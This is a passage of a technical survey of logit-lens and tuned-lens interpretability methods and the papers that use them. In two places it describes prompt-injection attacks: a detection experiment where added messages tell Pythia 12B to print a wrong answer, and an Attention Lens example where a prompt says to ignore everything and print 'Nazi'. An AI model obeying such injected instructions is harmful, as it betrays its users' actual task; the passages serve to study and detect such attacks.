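$$z_t = W_U\, N\Big(h_t^{\ell} + \sum_{k>\ell}\big(\text{Attn}^k + \text{MLP}^k\big)_t\Big), \qquad \text{LogitLens}^{\ell}_t = W_U\, N\big(h_t^{\ell}\big).$$

In the second formula, $N$ takes its divisor from the intermediate vector.

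In a toy model, the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, "piano" with the row $(1,0)$ in $W_U$ and "trumpet" with the row $(0,1)$. Before the last layer, the stream is $(7,1)$. The readout divides this by its root mean square, 5, which gives "piano" a logit of 1.4 and "trumpet" 0.2, or probabilities of 77% and 23%. The last layer rotates any vector $(x_1,x_2)$ by 90 degrees by adding $(-x_1-x_2,\; x_1-x_2)$ to it. Here it adds $(-8,6)$, so the stream ends at $(-1,7)$ and the model predicts "trumpet" with a probability of 83%.

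The first coordinate already held the evidence for "trumpet", in a form that the last layer converts, but the readout gave "piano". The readout doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the last layer is an attention layer that fetches $(-8,6)$ from another position, because the numbers are the same in both. In that second case, "piano" would be a fair description of the earlier state, and "trumpet" would be new information.

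Some descriptions leave out the normalisation, including the formula on the Northeastern Bau Lab course page with the "Miles Davis" example. In this small model, leaving it out keeps the tokens in the same order but raises the probability of "piano" from 77% to 99.8%.

### What the readouts looked like in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer version of GPT-2 as it read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Then came rough guesses, often of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "an aut", for example, an early readout completed the word as "autoreceptor", and a later one correctly as "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally choose usually ranked near the top, even if it wasn't yet first.

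The input tokens seemed to disappear after a single layer. By then, the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input in KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). Readers suggested also comparing each layer with the input. In that comparison, the break between the input and the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

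Another test used a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The model might have copied it late from the earlier position, or carried it through several layers in a form the logit lens can't decode.

The logit lens might not have worked, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. A layer with a residual connection can easily leave its input unchanged, which tends to preserve the same coordinates from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. These reasons suggest that the vectors will change gradually, but don't guarantee it.

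### The joint result of the earlier components

The logit lens avoids one of the problems with separate scores. It decodes what all the earlier components have produced together, so anything that one of them erased is already gone. Its exact relation to direct logit attribution is

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\ell}_w = u_w\cdot\beta + \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma^{\ell}}\sum_{c\,\le\,\ell}\text{DLA}_w(c),$$

where the sum runs over the embedding and every component up to layer $\ell$, $\sigma^{\ell}$ is the divisor of the intermediate vector, and $\sigma^*$ is the divisor of the final one. The readout gives only this sum and not its terms.

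In 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook for examining the contributions of the attention and MLP sub-blocks within each block. One way to do this is to decode the stream between the two sub-blocks. In the earlier worked example with one head and one MLP, the logit is 0 at the start, 1.265 after the head and 1 after the MLP. The MLP's step of −0.265 matches its ablation result, because only the final normalisation comes after it. The head's step of +1.265 doesn't match the fall of 1 from removing the head, because the readout after the head doesn't include the MLP's response to the head.

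The change between two readouts therefore measures a component's full effect on the output only if no other component follows it. For an earlier component, the change doesn't show whether later layers will use what was added, erase it, or depend on a part that doesn't decode to any word, such as the information a previous-token head adds for an induction head to use.

### Decoding single components

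Researchers soon applied the same projection to the outputs of single components, and then to the weights. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that an MLP's output should decode to the change it makes to the prediction.

They found that whole MLP outputs mostly didn't decode to anything readable, so they decoded the vectors that single neurons add. Graduate students looked for patterns among the top 30 tokens for 120 such vectors from GPT-2, spending 8.5 minutes on each. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". 37% of the top tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The figure for whole MLP outputs was 11.8%, excluding patterns of only common words and punctuation.

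Geva and colleagues also increased the weights of ten of these vectors, which reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, so at least some of the lists describe what the vectors do when the model runs. But most of the top tokens fitted no pattern, and only four of a vector's top 30 tokens had to share a pattern for it to count.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a model's weights, including the attention matrices, without running the model on any text. For one attention head, in this report's notation, they compute

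$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_U^{\top},$$

a table with one entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. Each entry estimates how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. As a test, they used the vocabulary to carry weights from a film-review classifier into a different model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy with no further training, where guessing would give 50%.

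This brings back the problem of scoring one part at a time. The table for a head describes its direct effect if its input is a plain token embedding, but a head in a later layer receives a mixture of everything earlier layers added. Dar and colleagues also leave out normalisation and biases. A neuron's list of tokens likewise doesn't show erasure.

Functions can also be spread over several components. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that MLPs 6 and 18 in Llama-2-7B both promote the suffix "-ing". It also found that a single MLP in OLMo-7B promotes both "-ly" and "else".

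### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The lens works much less well on some other models. In the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, the smallest in its family, it returns extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, according to a forum discussion of *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*. One participant traced some of the model's oddness to its embeddings. Their average length is 11.4, and their mean vector has length 11, so every token's embedding consists mostly of the same constant vector.

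In GPT-2, decoding a token's embedding directly almost always returns the input token. In GPT-Neo, it always returns the token with the longest embedding, whatever the input. This explains why the lens fails at the start of GPT-Neo, but not what goes wrong in the middle layers.

nostalgebraist's remedy for GPT-Neo was to keep the last layer and skip only the ones before it:

$$W_U\, N\big(h^{\ell} + F_L(h^{\ell})\big),$$

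where $F_L$ is everything the last layer adds. The remedy helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on the version with 2.7 billion parameters and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

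Belrose and colleagues also tested the lens for bias. Over a large set of texts, they averaged the probability that the lens gave each token in the vocabulary, then did the same for the model's final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

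The method's bias toward certain tokens is so large that a change in the readout from one layer to the next may reflect that bias as much as anything in the prompt. Belrose and colleagues therefore advise against treating the sequence of readouts as a belief that the model updates on evidence, since a rational belief shouldn't move in a predictable direction.

### Change of representation across layers

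Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The average update from the later layers may be far from zero, and the model may come to rely on that average as a constant. The logit lens sets these updates to zero, which removes the constant and causes the same problem as zero ablation.

The other reason is that the representation itself changes with depth, as in the rotation example. To measure this, the researchers computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B and compared the matrices between layers. Each matrix records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with enormous variance appear around layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Even without them, the matrices become steadily less similar as the distance between layers grows, and they often change sharply in the final layer.

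Very large coordinates can distort a readout by enlarging the normalization divisor, which shrinks the influence of all the other coordinates, and by raising the logit of any token whose row in $W_U$ points the same way. If a later layer removes these large values, the model's own output has neither problem. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives for the same purpose.

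### The remainder in a jet expansion

Chen and colleagues describe exactly what the logit lens leaves out. A jet is a Taylor expansion cut off after a chosen number of terms and treated as a function. Let $v(h) = W_U N(h)$ be the final decoding step. Expanding it around the intermediate vector $h^{\ell}$ and evaluating the result at the final vector $h^{L}$ gives

$$v(h^{L}) = \underbrace{v(h^{\ell})}_{\text{logit lens}} + \underbrace{Dv(h^{\ell})\,(h^{L}-h^{\ell})}_{\text{first-order term}} + \cdots + \delta ,$$

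where $Dv$ is the Jacobian of $v$ and $\delta$ is the remainder. The logit lens keeps only the first term, so its remainder is the whole difference between the final logits and the readout.

The rotation example shows how the remainder behaves as we add terms. The true logits are −0.2 for "piano" and 1.4 for "trumpet".

| Highest term kept | "piano" | "trumpet" | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
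| zeroth (logit lens) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| first | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.41 |
| second | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.58 |
| third | −1.2 | 3.4 | 2.24 |

The first-order term already puts "trumpet" ahead, but adding more terms makes the error grow again. The normalisation divides by a square root, so its Taylor series converges only for small enough changes, and the last layer's change of $(-8,6)$ is too large. Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder may not vanish, and present their expansions as ways to rewrite the model's computation, without promising a close approximation.

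On GPT-Neo-2.7B they found the higher-order readouts more meaningful than the logit lens. This shows less about the intermediate state than it seems to, because every term after the first uses $h^{L}$, which already includes the later layers' contributions. A version of the method that gives each block its own term reproduced the logits of several GPT models with an average cosine similarity close to 1 over 100 sentences. But an analyst can adjust the weights on those terms to make the remainder small. As with the frozen maps, a close match to the output doesn't show that the division among blocks is right.

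### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the lens to study why small open models fail to count letters. A typical task is to give the number of i's in "distribution" as the next token. They tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

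The researchers first checked whether the models represent the count at all. A poor readout doesn't show that the count is missing, because the right answer may be decodable in some other way, as Kongmanee (2025) points out in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors and tested it on words it hadn't seen. At the last token of the word, it recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information doesn't reach that position.

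They then used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers, decoding the stream before each attention layer, before each MLP and at the end. At each point they computed

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{the correct answer}),$$

averaged over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last MLP, at about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models had similar profiles.

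Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed. Their strongest evidence is the figures for the last MLP. If the researchers used the final normalisation for both readouts, the change across that MLP equals the effect of removing it, as in the worked example. This equality isn't guaranteed for the other components, because removing one could change the outputs of later ones.

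However, a widening gap $\Delta_p$ does not by itself show that the model suppresses the correct answer, because the gap also widens if the wrong answer gains probability while the correct one stays the same. The average also includes only prompts that the model answers incorrectly, so the final gap has to be positive. If the intermediate readouts give both answers similar probabilities, the gap will widen by the end even if the correct answer was never ahead.

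One of the paper's own results adds to this doubt. The last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of the usual wrong answer by about 30%, but its attention heads and MLP together widened the gap between the wrong and correct answers by only 17 points. If both numbers are percentage points for the same prompts, the correct answer's probability must have risen too.

Activation patching gave some independent support. Patching in the original output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B (the denoising direction) lowered the preference for the correct answer instead of raising it. The experiments identified no head that specialised in carrying letter counts to the end of the prompt. Together with the classifier results, this is fairly good evidence that the models encode the count but fail to use it, and weaker evidence that particular components actively suppress it.

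### Why researchers still use it

The logit lens needs no training data and has no parameters to fit, so an analyst can apply it to a new model in minutes. It also avoids a risk of trained classifiers, which can learn to extract information that the model's own unembedding would miss. If the correct answer appears clearly in a logit lens readout, the unembedding would produce that answer from the same vector.

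The logit lens is also most reliable near the end of the model, where many questions about predictions arise. After the last layer its remainder is zero, and just before that it leaves out only a few components. How far back it stays useful depends on the model. In GPT-2 the readouts make sense from about the middle, while the smallest GPT-Neo gives almost no sensible readouts until the last layer.

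The logit lens is also convenient for comparing prompts within one model. Kongmanee gave GPT-2 questions with several documents, one of which contained the answer, and recorded the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed there. On average, these layers were further apart when the relevant document was in the middle than when it was first or last. If the lens distorts all the prompts similarly, the comparison can be informative even where the individual readouts are poor.

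## The tuned lens

The tuned lens works like the logit lens, but it first passes the vector through a map trained for that layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a replacement for the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}^{\ell}_t = W_U\, N\big(A_\ell\, h_t^{\ell} + b_\ell\big).$$

The translator for layer $\ell$ consists of the $d \times d$ matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$. The vector represents the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for the change of representation between layers.

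In the earlier rotation example, the logit lens decoded $(7,1)$ as "piano" because it skipped the last layer's rotation. A translator can make that rotation itself:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 7\\ 1\end{pmatrix} + b = \begin{pmatrix} -1\\ 7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The readout is now "trumpet" with a probability of 83%, the same as the model's own prediction.

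### Training the translators

Belrose and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train each translator to minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{\ell})\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the model's final distribution at position $t$, $q_t^{\ell}$ is the distribution from the lens, and the average runs over a large set of texts. The target is the model's own output, not the word that actually came next. If the model is going to make a mistake, the lens learns to give the same mistake, so it has no incentive to extract information that the model itself fails to use. Classifiers trained on the right answers don't have this safeguard.

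Each translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Where possible, the tokens come from a held-out part of the model's training dataset. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The researchers could instead have trained a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this would need far more parameters. With a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix would have about 100 million entries, compared with 4 million for a translator. The researchers also found that new unembeddings took longer to train than translators and often predicted worse.

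### Perplexity and bias compared with the logit lens

The researchers tested the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and GPT-NeoX-20B. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a lens gives more probability to the token that comes next. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family. In BLOOM 560M, this was true with or without nostalgebraist's partial fix for GPT-Neo, which was to keep the model's last layer as part of each lens.

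On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also had much less of the bias toward particular tokens that the researchers had found in the logit lens.

A lens trained to match the output should match it better than an untrained one, so both improvements show that the training worked, but not that the readouts describe what the intermediate vectors contain.

In transfer tests on Pythia 12B, a translator trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. Performance dropped more between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the explanation that translators correct for gradual changes in representation.

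Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also carried over to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, they did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than translators trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations with an assistant, there was no significant difference.

### Causal basis extraction

A trained map could match the output by using features of the vector that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which works as follows:

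1. Find the direction in the residual vector whose mean ablation changes the lens's output the most, measured by KL divergence.
2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and repeat.
3. Ablate each of these directions in the model's own residual stream, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, three quarters of the way through the model, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. The researchers saw no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, at least at that layer.

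However, the lens and the model could use the same feature differently. In a second experiment, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M, replaced their values with values from another text, and checked whether the readout and the model's output changed in similar ways. The changes agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

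### Detecting injected instructions

The researchers also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tells the model to disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every option at every layer, then fitted standard outlier detectors to the normal prompts only.

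The table shows results for one detector, local outlier factor. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The baseline measures how far the middle layer's vector is from those of normal prompts, without decoding it into words.

| Task | Accuracy without and with the attack | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
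|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC-TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
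| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The gap between the two lenses depends partly on the detector. With a different detector, isolation forest, the logit lens scored 0.89 on BoolQ instead of 0.61. The baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge, so these results don't show that decoding the vectors into words helps detect attacks. The attack was also a single fixed message, and the detectors might do worse against more varied attacks.

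### Prediction and content

If a lens could be any function of the residual vector, the one that minimised the training loss would be

$$q^{*}(w \mid h) = \mathbb E\big[\,p(w) \mid h\,\big],$$

the average of the model's final distributions over all the texts that produce the vector $h$ at that layer. A translator followed by the unembedding can only approximate this average, but the formula shows what training rewards. It rewards a forecast of the output given $h$, using anything in $h$ that correlates with the output.

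For example, suppose an early vector records only that the next word will be a colour. If the model's final distributions in such cases average 50% "red", 30% "blue" and 20% "green", the best possible lens gives those probabilities every time. Its top token is "red" for both a question about Mars and one about Neptune. No readout of the vector would list "some colour", even though that is the information it contains.

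The rotation example has the same problem. In its second version, the last layer is an attention layer that fetches $(-8,6)$ from another position. If the layer fetches the same vector in all the training texts, a translator with $A = I$ and $b = (-8,6)$ also turns $(7,1)$ into $(-1,7)$, so the readout is "trumpet" before the information has arrived from the other position.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report such readouts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On one prompt, the model had to work out that the question was about Mars and then answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The Jacobian lens, which the same paper introduced, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" appeared in some tuned lens readouts, but further down the list. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens "too good at its job". For the same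 reason, Barez and colleagues class both the logit lens and the tuned lens as estimates of the next token.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) raises a related objection. Token embeddings already contain a lot of information about which words tend to follow which, and a linear map that rotates the embeddings substantially can recover this information. A tuned lens could therefore produce an "intermediate prediction" that the model hasn't made yet.

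Matching the output can also be the wrong goal. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where language models receive pieces of an image, and measured how often the readouts were interpretable. The tuned lens did 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens in one of four models and worse in the other three. In one of those three, it raised the share of interpretable readouts in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. One likely reason is that these models usually get no training on what to predict at an image position, so their output there may have little to do with the image.

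### The bias term in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also examined which part of the translator gives the tuned lens its advantage over the logit lens. In layers 0 to 33, roughly the first third of the model, the directions that the two lenses assign to the same token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. These directions depend on the matrix $A_\ell$ but not on $b_\ell$, so the matrix does very little in these layers. When the researchers removed $b_\ell$, the difference between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. The advantage in these layers therefore comes almost entirely from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input.

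This fits the formula for the best possible lens. If the vector contains almost no information about the output, the best prediction is the model's average output over all texts, and adding a constant is enough to approximate that average.

The matrix may also stay close to the identity because of how translators are trained. They start at the identity, and *LatentLens* notes that the usual weight penalty pushes them back toward it. There might be a better linear map that training didn't find. Still, the result answers one version of the objection in *Bigram Subnetworks*, because a matrix this close to the identity doesn't rotate the embeddings much.

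In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) interpret early readouts differently. They used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first guess common words and then refine the guesses as they take in more context.

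They ran two checks to see whether the common words came from the lens instead of the model. First, they averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the early readouts with the final output. The averages matched, so the lens wasn't giving common tokens too much probability overall. They then retrained the lens with the influence of the token "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. They also argued that a fault in the training should affect all layers, whereas common tokens dominate only the early ones. They concluded that the readouts reflect information in the early vectors.

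The matching averages are weak evidence. The best possible lens matches the model's average output by definition, even at a layer whose vectors contain no information. It also defaults to common tokens only where the vectors contain little information about the output, so we would expect the difference between early and late layers in either case.

The retraining experiment is stronger because it shows that the result doesn't depend on giving "the" its full weight, but it covers only one token. If the reduced weight applied only where "the" was the model's top prediction, the lens could still have learned that "the" is common, since the model gives it some probability in many other places.

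Neither check removes $b_\ell$. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly gives rare tokens in early layers, and attributed this to the lens failing to decode those layers. If the bias finding also holds for their models, removing $b_\ell$ would make the tuned lens give mostly rare tokens too. Both papers conclude that early vectors contain little information about the final prediction, but they differ on whether the common words come from the model or from the lens. The bias finding favours the second explanation, but Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude models, so settling the question would require repeating the test on these four models.

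The answer also affects another result. Gupta and colleagues found that when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top of the readout around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. They interpret this as evidence that easier words need fewer layers. But a lens that gives "the" by default in early layers will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet settled on it.

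The constant $b_\ell$ does not affect a comparison if it cancels out. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) passes attention heads' outputs through $A_\ell$ before scoring how much each source position supports the answer. The contribution of $b_\ell$ is the same for every position, so it cancels out when the method compares positions. The method still gives a low score to a head whose output supports the answer only after a later MLP has processed it.

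### When a prediction settles

Analysts sometimes need a forecast of the output, for example to find the prediction depth, the layer after which the top token stops changing. The logit lens may give the wrong token until the late layers only because it can't decode the earlier vectors. Training the lens to match the output reduces this problem.

Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to each question stopped changing, using 143 saved versions of the model. If both measure difficulty, they should rise together. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens's training didn't use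 the saved versions, so these correlations are better evidence for the lens than its low perplexity is.

The tuned lens also doesn't always reproduce the final output. When the prompt contained examples with wrong answers, its readouts at an intermediate layer of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models were more accurate than the models' final answers, which were no better than chance.

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to test whether models settle on wrong answers at later layers than right ones. They tested five models on eleven multiple-choice datasets, some of them in several versions. The probability of the chosen answer rose sharply at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Of the 85 correlations between being wrong and settling late, 81 were positive,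 but 58 were below 0.3. The lens's default preferences should have little effect on this comparison, because the same translators apply to both groups.

The tuned lens's forecast can still settle on an answer before the model has computed it. In the Mars example, an analyst using the tuned lens would conclude that the model had reached "red" by layer 38. As a precaution, the analyst can ask similar questions with less common answers and see whether the right colour still appears that early.

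Activation patching can check the tuned lens's readout without using the lens. Gupta and colleagues ran a model on a sentiment question and copied the residual vector at the answer position into the same layer of a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch came at about the layer where the valid options first filled the top ranks of the tuned lens readout. In Llama3-8B, the valid options filled the top ranks only after the switch, because tokens such as "neutral" and lowercase versions of the letters took some of those ranks.

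## Lenses for future tokens, attention heads, gradients and free-text descriptions

The logit lens and the tuned lens turn a residual vector into a ranking of candidates for the next token. From 2023 onward, researchers applied the same idea to later tokens, single attention heads and gradients. They also began to replace the ranked list with a description written by a language model.

### Future Lens

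Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B predicts "New", then "York", then "City". A next-token lens applied at "in" is meant to decode only "New". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the vector at "in" also holds enough information to predict "York".

Their simplest method resembles the tuned lens. For each of the model's 28 layers, they trained a linear map from the vector $h_t^{\ell}$ to the final-layer vector at the next position, $h_{t+1}^{L}$, and decoded the result as usual.

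Another method runs the model on an unrelated prompt, replaces the vector at the last position in layer $\ell$ with $h_t^{\ell}$ from the original run, and lets the remaining layers run. With ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", this generally did worse than the linear maps. The researchers then trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of words, so that the new run's predictions would match the original run's.

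The trained prompts predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy on 1,000 test tokens. The linear maps did best at layer 14, with about 25% accuracy. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. Accuracy for the immediate next token, however, was highest at the last layer. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information about later words that a next-token readout would miss.

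The 48% overstates what the vector alone provides. According to the paper's formulas, the new run also receives the tokens in between, so it has "New" in its input when it predicts "York". The linear maps don't receive these tokens. The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours easy text. Accuracy ranged from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

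Like the logit lens, Future Lens decodes the combined result of all the earlier components without separating them. It also gives some information about later positions, which can take information from this vector through attention. But a successful readout doesn't show that the model uses the information when it reaches "York".

### Attention Lens

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, trained a separate lens for each attention head. Each lens multiplies the head's output by a learned matrix with one row per vocabulary token, trained to bring the resulting distribution close to the model's final one. Each matrix has about 38 million entries, so the lenses for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have 5.5 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as the model. Training took about 1,200 GPU-hours for each layer's twelve lenses, or roughly 14,000 in total.

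One example uses head 8 in layer 9. When the prompt asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red", the head's top tokens were mostly punctuation and common words. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list began with "German", "Holocaust" and "Naz". The head's output changed with the prompt, but the head may only have copied information about the attacker's word, which was in the prompt. The example doesn't show that the head helped the attack succeed.

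The training objective also makes such lists hard to interpret. Suppose two heads both attend to the word "Paris", and either head's output is enough to identify that word. One head raises the logit of "France", while the other adds something that no later component uses. Both outputs contain the same information about the final prediction, so the best possible lens gives the same list for both, even though ablation would distinguish them.

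Sakarvadia and colleagues suggested that training the lenses to relate a head's output to the input might work better, but they hadn't tried this. They compared a few readouts from the trained lenses with those from the model's own unembedding, judged the trained lenses' readouts richer, and left quantitative tests to future work. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), which describes the same tool, still reports lenses only for GPT-2 Small.

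Attention Lens shows the output of a single attention head in more detail, but not how that output combines with the output of other components. If a later head erases it, the lens still produces the same list of tokens. Because the lens was trained using the model's final predictions, the list may reflect how later components usually transform the head's output, but it doesn't show whether they did so on this prompt.

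### Backward Lens

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) decodes the changes that training would make to a model's weights. Suppose we want a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". We compute a loss $\mathcal L$, which is large when the probability of "Paris" is small, and then its gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

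For an MLP, this gradient is a whole matrix, but it has a simple structure. Let $W$ be one of the MLP's two weight matrices, which computes $z_i = W x_i$ at each position $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ affects only coordinate $a$ of each $z_i$, and it does so at a rate of $x_{i,b}$. The model uses the same weight at all $n$ positions, so the chain rule adds up their effects:

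$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_{ab}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{i,a}\,x_{i,b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product of a forward input $x_i$ and a backward signal $\delta_i$. With a single position, $x=(2,1)$ and $\delta=(-3,1)$, for example, the gradient is

$$\delta x^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -6 & -3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

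Each token contributes a matrix to the gradient whose rows are all multiples of $x$ and whose columns are all multiples of $\delta$, so the rank of the full gradient is at most the number of tokens in the prompt. In GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, the rank equalled that number more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was 1 because only the final position affects the loss.

An analyst can thus decode a handful of vectors instead of thousands of neurons. Katz and colleagues apply the logit lens to the vectors that have the same width as the residual stream, which are the forward inputs for $W_{\text{in}}$ and the backward signals for $W_{\text{out}}$.

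At the top of the model, leaving out the final normalisation, the backward signal is

$$\delta = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_w ,$$

where $w$ is the target token, $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$ and $u_k$ is that token's row in $W_U$. Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds the target's row. This is why the researchers look at the lowest-ranked tokens in the readout of $\delta_i$.

"Backward Lens" calls the gradient update to an MLP layer "imprint and shift". In $W_{\text{in}}$, the update adds or subtracts copies of the inputs, which makes neurons more or less active when similar inputs return. In $W_{\text{out}}$, it changes the column of a neuron with activation $a$ by $-\eta a\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. On the same input, the neuron's contribution changes by $-\eta a^2\delta$. Since $a^2$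 is never negative, this pushes the output towards the target whatever the sign of the activation.

The readouts partly fit this account. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the input at "for" decoded to "team", and the lowest-ranked token for the backward signal there was "Paris". At "Messi", where the signal was equally strong, the lowest-ranked tokens were fragments such as "igmat". In another example, which used GPT-2 Small, "Paris" appeared in most layers. This is not very surprising, because residual connections carry the signal from the top of the model directly to every earlier layer.

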